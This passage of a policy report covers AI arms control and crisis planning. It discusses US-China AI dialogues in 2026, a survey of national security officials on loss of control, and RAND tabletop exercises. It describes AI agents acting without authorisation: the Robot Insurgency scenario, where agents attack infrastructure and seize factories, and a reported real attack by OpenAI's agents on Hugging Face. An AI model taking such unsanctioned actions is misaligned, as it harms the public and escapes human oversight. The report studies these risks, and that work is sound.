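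The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with the scientists who opposed building the hydrogen bomb. They told the defence secretary in January 1950 that it would be "foolhardy altruism" for the United States to give up the weapon voluntarily, and they urged the government to find out whether it could be built. Truman overruled the scientists on 31 January, after a meeting of about seven minutes in which he asked whether the Russians could make such a bomb and his advisers said they could. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

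Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was probably right, but the United States never offered such restraint, and a Soviet test would have given it some warning that a pledge had been broken. An AI project would have no equivalent of a test that instruments can detect from thousands of kilometres away, so a simple pledge would be much riskier for AI than it would have been for the hydrogen bomb.

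### The breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had already given up the American weapons in 1969. According to Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of using them, while the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, supported ending the programme. This is the only one of the three cases in which the president went against the chiefs. The weapons were of doubtful military value, so officers would probably fight much harder to keep AI.

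The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount how the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded military and political leaders to pursue weapons made with new genetic methods. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people.

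In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

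Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention came into force. The breach was not disastrous for the United States, partly because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage over a nuclear power. A secret AI project might bring a larger advantage, and it would not need 14 years to do so. A state could also hide it inside a civilian organisation more easily than the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, since most advanced AI development is already civilian.

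### Restraint without a halt

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes mutual restraint that would not require anyone to stop developing AI. He offers this plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", as an alternative to MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. They would avoid using new AI to dominate other countries, and they would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough not to fall decisively behind.

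The most important part is resilience. Mazarr wants governments to protect infrastructure, train the public, and hide, disperse and defend their AI facilities so that no surprise attack could succeed. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side was confident it could retaliate after an attack, and he wants to reproduce that confidence.

Mazarr's plan depends on his belief that superintelligence will come through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country would face a moment when it had to attack or lose. This belief is most likely to be wrong in an intelligence explosion. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change everything, that leaders might act on a mistaken fear of one, and that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His plan is a sensible way to lower the risk of war if AI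 improves gradually. But it would do nothing to slow an explosion, and hidden and dispersed facilities would make a later limit on development harder to verify.

### Anthropic's option to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude was building itself faster than expected and called for an option to slow AI development, according to Tom's Hardware. Governments could prepare such an option without slowing down now, by agreeing on measurements, installing monitoring equipment and rehearsing a halt. If the danger grew, they would already have a way to check each other. These preparations would also be easier to negotiate than a halt, because no government would have to give up anything immediately.

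The main objection is that governments might never use the option. The leading country would be most reluctant to stop just when its AI was improving fastest, and clear evidence of an explosion might arrive too late. It would help to agree in advance on a trigger for stopping, such as AI doing a certain share of AI research. But the companies measure that share themselves and could change how they count it.

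In practice, there might be little room for an agreement to stop. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build the technology first, although he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He favours slowing down enough for safety work to keep up. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar replied that this was insufficient and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Neither policy would bind China if only the United States adopted it.

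### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026. At the first, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that there had been no official dialogue on the subject since May 2024.

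On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI" throughout. The two statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, otherwise differ little, though the White House promised the next exchange by November and the Chinese government in November.

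The channel would let a government explain that an attack was an accident, which is useful after a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Without those reports, the channel would be of little use because officials might not know about the incident they were asked to explain.

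Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the next round on 10 November. He said the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. In the Shenzhen dialogue, they would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests don't limit capabilities by themselves, but they could be useful later, since two governments cannot cap a capability that they measure differently.

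Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He also said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

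According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. Xinhua's report of what Xi told Trump, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was equally general. The public evidence for the military rule is therefore one American official's description of a private conversation.

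Even if Bessent reported the leaders' words exactly, it is hard to know what they promised. They might have meant that a commander must approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

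On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, called this a new move for a president who had firmly opposed regulation. Trump did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

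None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, how powerful its models may become, or how much of its AI research may be done by AI. Both governments have rejected a slowdown, though Beijing has been less blunt. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed that it led China by at least a year. A freeze that both countries kept would preserve that lead, so his objection is stronger against stopping alone than against stopping together. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

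China has not explicitly confirmed this. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about calls from American executives to slow down, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development. Chinese specialists who favour cooperation also have modest aims. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one at Tsinghua University who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommends exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents, partly because one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

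Those suggestions are close to what the two governments have begun to do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and decide what counts as a serious incident.

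## What officials say in surveys and choose in exercises

No government has yet faced an intelligence explosion. Researchers have tried to learn how security officials would react to one by asking them what they expect and by having them act out imaginary crises. Most of this work is American, and it is better evidence of what officials worry about than of what they would do.

### The 2026 survey

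In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people with experience in national security. The institute recruited respondents through its professional networks and then asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for completing a questionnaire of more than 70 questions. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and about 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

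The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey and was a partner in the project. The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind, advised on the questions, and two of its staff co-wrote the report.

The way the institute chose people is a bigger problem than the funding. About 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An officer who thought AI was overrated was less likely to be invited, and less likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. A larger sample chosen the same way would not reduce this bias, because sample size only affects errors due to chance. Yet in the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction.

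### Loss of control

The typical respondent expected AGI in 2032 and superintelligence about five years later, though 20 respondents thought AI would never reach superintelligence. Five years is much longer than the months this step would take in an intelligence explosion, and it would probably give rivals time to catch up and governments time to respond. Many respondents may therefore expect very powerful AI without expecting an intelligence explosion.

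When asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years, respondents gave a median answer of 33%, and 87% answered 10% or more. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release, misreports this result as 33% of respondents expecting it to happen. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but the median respondent thought it probably wouldn't.

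Respondents were less worried about a catastrophe than about losing control of AI. Only 26% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing over 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. This is slightly odd, because the press release says the loss-of-control question was about AI that nobody could bring back under control. Respondents might expect such systems to do limited damage, or they might have answered each question without considering the other.

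Their answers may already be out of date. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

### How much risk they would accept

The press release opens by claiming that a majority of national security experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or 34 people, who make up less than a third of all respondents. Fewer than half of the 56 clearly thought the risk was too high, with 25 putting it in a higher range than the one they would accept, nine in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. Even if the institute had picked the 56 at random, the margin of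 error would be about 13 percentage points.

Respondents also disagreed about how high a chance of catastrophe they would accept. About 35% set their limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name one.

Despite their worries, the officials as a group did not call for slowing down. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed, a gap of about three people between the last two groups. However, only 10% wanted to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind most likely to take over AI research. Most preferred systems that were narrower, less autonomous or both. A government that followed this preference would have to steer its developers away from the systems they are now trying to build.

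About 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, although respondents rated international coordination the least effective protection against a catastrophe. As with the Gallup poll, the question was about weapons, so the result is only indirect evidence of support for a limit on superintelligence.

### Whether the government understands AGI

The survey has no figures on how well officials understand AGI. Respondents answered an open question about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI, and a question worded that way was bound to produce complaints.

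The most common complaint was that the government underestimates the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Others thought officials expected too much of AI in some areas and too little in others. A few rejected AGI as a useful idea, partly because companies can define it in whatever way attracts investors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement that the government lacks technical staff and cannot test advanced models by itself, so it must rely on what the companies tell it. Several respondents preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" approach, which they thought would make the government even more dependent on a few companies.

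This dependence would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, because if a company told the White House that its research had suddenly sped up tenfold, officials might have no staff of their own who could check. Respondents were evenly split on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. They also said no process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision.

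The survey is good evidence that many experienced people who work on AI and security take loss of control seriously, but not that most people in the Pentagon do. Many respondents may have no say in what happens next, and some people who do, such as Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, have sounded much less worried in public.

### How RAND's exercises work

People may act differently when they have to choose quickly between bad options. RAND has tried to recreate that pressure in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, a study from the 1990s, mentions earlier "Day After" exercises on the spread of nuclear weapons.

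Ten to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, who make up the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss the options their imaginary staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action to the president. The scenario then jumps forward in time, usually to a worse situation, and they advise the president again. An exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

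RAND's analysts go through the exercise notes to find the information players wanted, the capabilities they lacked and the plans they wished already existed. They do not score the players or count votes. Rich Girven of RAND described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". When he wrote, his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, which ranged from economic disruption to rogue AI. RAND had not yet published the results of one scenario, called Cyber Surprise. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total number of exercises is now in the hundreds.

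### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario closest to a race for superintelligence. The scenario begins with an American intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers to be AGI and asks the government for direct support.

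The players wanted to know whether the technical claims in the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement were true. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many suggested more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures would be a form of steering, though their purpose was to speed up development.

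Players disagreed mainly about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's dangers wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Countering China's progress and reaching an understanding with it can both count as preventing, as defined here.

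Players' choices depended heavily on whether they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who believed this took more aggressive options seriously, even if these might make a crisis with China more dangerous, and wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures because they thought there was so little time. Game-theory models of racing would predict this behavior.

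Predd and colleagues do not say in their summary how many players wanted to disrupt the Chinese programme. "Countering" it could mean tightening export controls as well as sabotage or an attack. The exercise shows that American players considered acting against a rival's project, but not how many of them would have hacked or bombed it.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a crisis that starts with a cyberattack of unknown origin. The attack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks.

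In all four runs, the players first tried to work out who was responsible, because the best response depended on the attacker and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

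Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible for the attack. Players wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have taken over, and make plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals. In every run, players said cooperation with other countries, including China, was now vital, and they wished a back channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, found such weapons unreliable in a separate study.

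The discovery that an AI had acted alone therefore changed how the players wanted to treat China, but it had less effect on their attitude to AI. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted plans for developing such systems quickly during the crisis. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans that players asked for, and a halt to AI development is not among them. A real government might also respond to a rogue AI by trying to build better AI faster.

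The exercise cannot show how much of the change was due to the attacker's identity. By the time players learned that no state was behind the attack, the danger had also become much worse and spread to every country. They might have wanted to cooperate with China against any global threat of that size, even one started by a terrorist group. RAND also adjusted the scenario and options slightly between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same choices.

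Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former members of the government, and 11 of those were in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings.

### What the players chose

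In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups rush to acquire similar biological weapons. The scenario is a useful comparison because it involves neither a race to AGI nor an AI with aims of its own. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. Players argued over whether AI had completely changed the biological threat or only made it larger, and whether the government should restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning.

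The table sorts the main proposals in the three scenarios into the three responses. Some proposals fit only loosely, because Two Moonshots is the one scenario about a race to more advanced AI.

| Scenario | Preventing | Steering | Preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (6 runs) | Counter China's progress, or reach an understanding with it | Give American companies money, energy and data | Find out what AI can really do, at home and abroad |
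| Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | None reported | Develop AI quickly for cyber defence | Identify the attacker, protect infrastructure, plan shutdowns, open a channel to Beijing |
| Viral Uplift (10 runs) | None reported | Restrict AI models | Watch for new diseases and for the spread of weapons |

Preparing is the only response prominent in all three. In Robot Insurgency it also came first, since the players wanted to identify the attacker before choosing between confronting China and working with it. RAND set up the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans the players lacked, so it is not surprising that they mostly asked for these. If a facilitator had asked which Chinese data centres to disable first, the players would have said more about preventing. The emphasis on preparing therefore may not show that officials naturally look for information before they act.

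### Racing and cooperation in Intelligence Rising

All the players in RAND's exercises represent the United States. If they decide to seek an agreement with China, no one in the exercise can accept, refuse or violate it.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, partly fills this gap. It grew out of a game that Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). Teams play governments, usually including the United States and China, and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, they choose which research and policies to pursue, and they can negotiate with one another or act in secret. Facilitators decide the results, partly by rolling dice.

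Facilitators later reviewed 43 games played over four years and found that races between teams tended to make the imaginary world unstable, even before anyone had built the most powerful AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Companies and their governments did not always want the same things. Weak cybersecurity could change who was ahead, and unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the direction of development.

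The fragility of the agreements is the most useful finding here, because it suggests what might happen after the point where RAND's exercises stop. Players in Robot Insurgency easily agreed that they should cooperate with China, but the teams in Intelligence Rising had to keep playing under the agreements they made, which they found harder.

But these are the impressions of people who ran the games, not the results of an experiment that compared different rules. If the rules make a race likely to end in disaster, players who race will usually do badly, whatever would happen in reality. The finding that good outcomes need cooperation may therefore partly reflect what the designers already believed. This objection applies less to the finding that agreements are hard to keep, which depends more on how the players treated one another.

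### What a two-hour crisis leaves out

Players in an exercise may be bolder than real officials because their mistakes can't lose an election, end a career or destroy a city. They may also be more cooperative because nobody will call them weak on television. It is hard to know which effect is stronger. RAND's exercises also leave out the president, who would make the final decision, so they can only show what the advisers would recommend.

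An exercise's designers choose the crisis its players face. The players in Two Moonshots had to respond to a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI, although there is no public evidence that one exists. Their choices show how Americans might react to a report of such a programme, but not whether such a report is likely. Players who spend an afternoon on this scenario might also return to work more convinced that a Chinese bid for AGI is coming.

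Most of the evidence also comes from Americans, though allied governments have at least begun to practise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet, and the three exercises together involved roughly three times as many officials as the four runs of Robot Insurgency. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. Few exercises anywhere include a team of real Chinese officials, and Americans who play the Chinese side can only act on what Americans believe about China. There also seems to be no public account of Chinese officials playing through a similar crisis among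 themselves.

Robot Insurgency identified a real problem more than a year before it arose in practice. The exercise's imaginary officials took a week to learn that AI agents had acted on their own, and OpenAI later took about as long to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. The real attack did far less harm, and a company rather than an intelligence agency identified the culprit. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments also announced a channel for AI incidents, close to what the players had asked for. These events support using exercises to find gaps, but they are a weak test of how officials would behave, since nobody had to decide whether to retaliate.

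### What Cold War games got right

American officials played many crisis games during the Cold War, and historians can compare some of them with what leaders actually did.

Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 war games from 1958 to 1972 in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018). The players, who came from the American political and military elite, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. In 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling ran games about the Berlin crisis for the Kennedy administration and found it hard to get players to start a war. Real presidents showed the same restraint. This match is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the games, because anyone who predicted that no president would use nuclear weapons in those years would have been right every time.

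In September 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran SIGMA II-64, a war game that explored whether bombing North Vietnam would make it stop supporting the war in the South. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. In the game, the bombing did not break North Vietnam's will, and the United States was drawn deeper into the war. Johnson began sustained bombing the following March anyway, with much the same result, as H. R. McMaster recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997).

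The game correctly predicted how North Vietnam would respond, even though Americans played the North Vietnamese. It was a much worse guide to American policy, since someone who had watched it might reasonably have expected Washington to reconsider. Exercises about AI could also be wrong about American policy. The players in Robot Insurgency concluded that they would need China's help, but a president who had spent months promising to beat China might not ask for it.

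Cold War players also had more relevant knowledge than players in AI exercises, since they knew what nuclear weapons did and had dealt with the Soviet Union for years. In Two Moonshots, the players could not agree on what AGI was, and their advice depended on which definition they used. Players' choices are therefore likely to change as they learn more about the technology, so an exercise from 2025 may be a poor guide to a crisis in 2028.

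Schelling thought games were most valuable when they surprised people, because people can't list the things that would never occur to them, however much analysis they do. Those surprises come mostly from opponents, which RAND's two-hour format doesn't include.

Better exercises would not be difficult to design. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changed conditions, for example by letting players identify the attacker quickly. RAND could also tell half of the groups that an AI had acted alone and the other half that Chinese hackers had directed it, with the damage kept the same. That would show how much this fact changes people's choices. Finding a real opponent is harder, but the joint exercises recommended by the Tsinghua specialist would provide one. If American and Chinese officials played through an AI accident together, each side could learn how the other would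 interpret its first moves.
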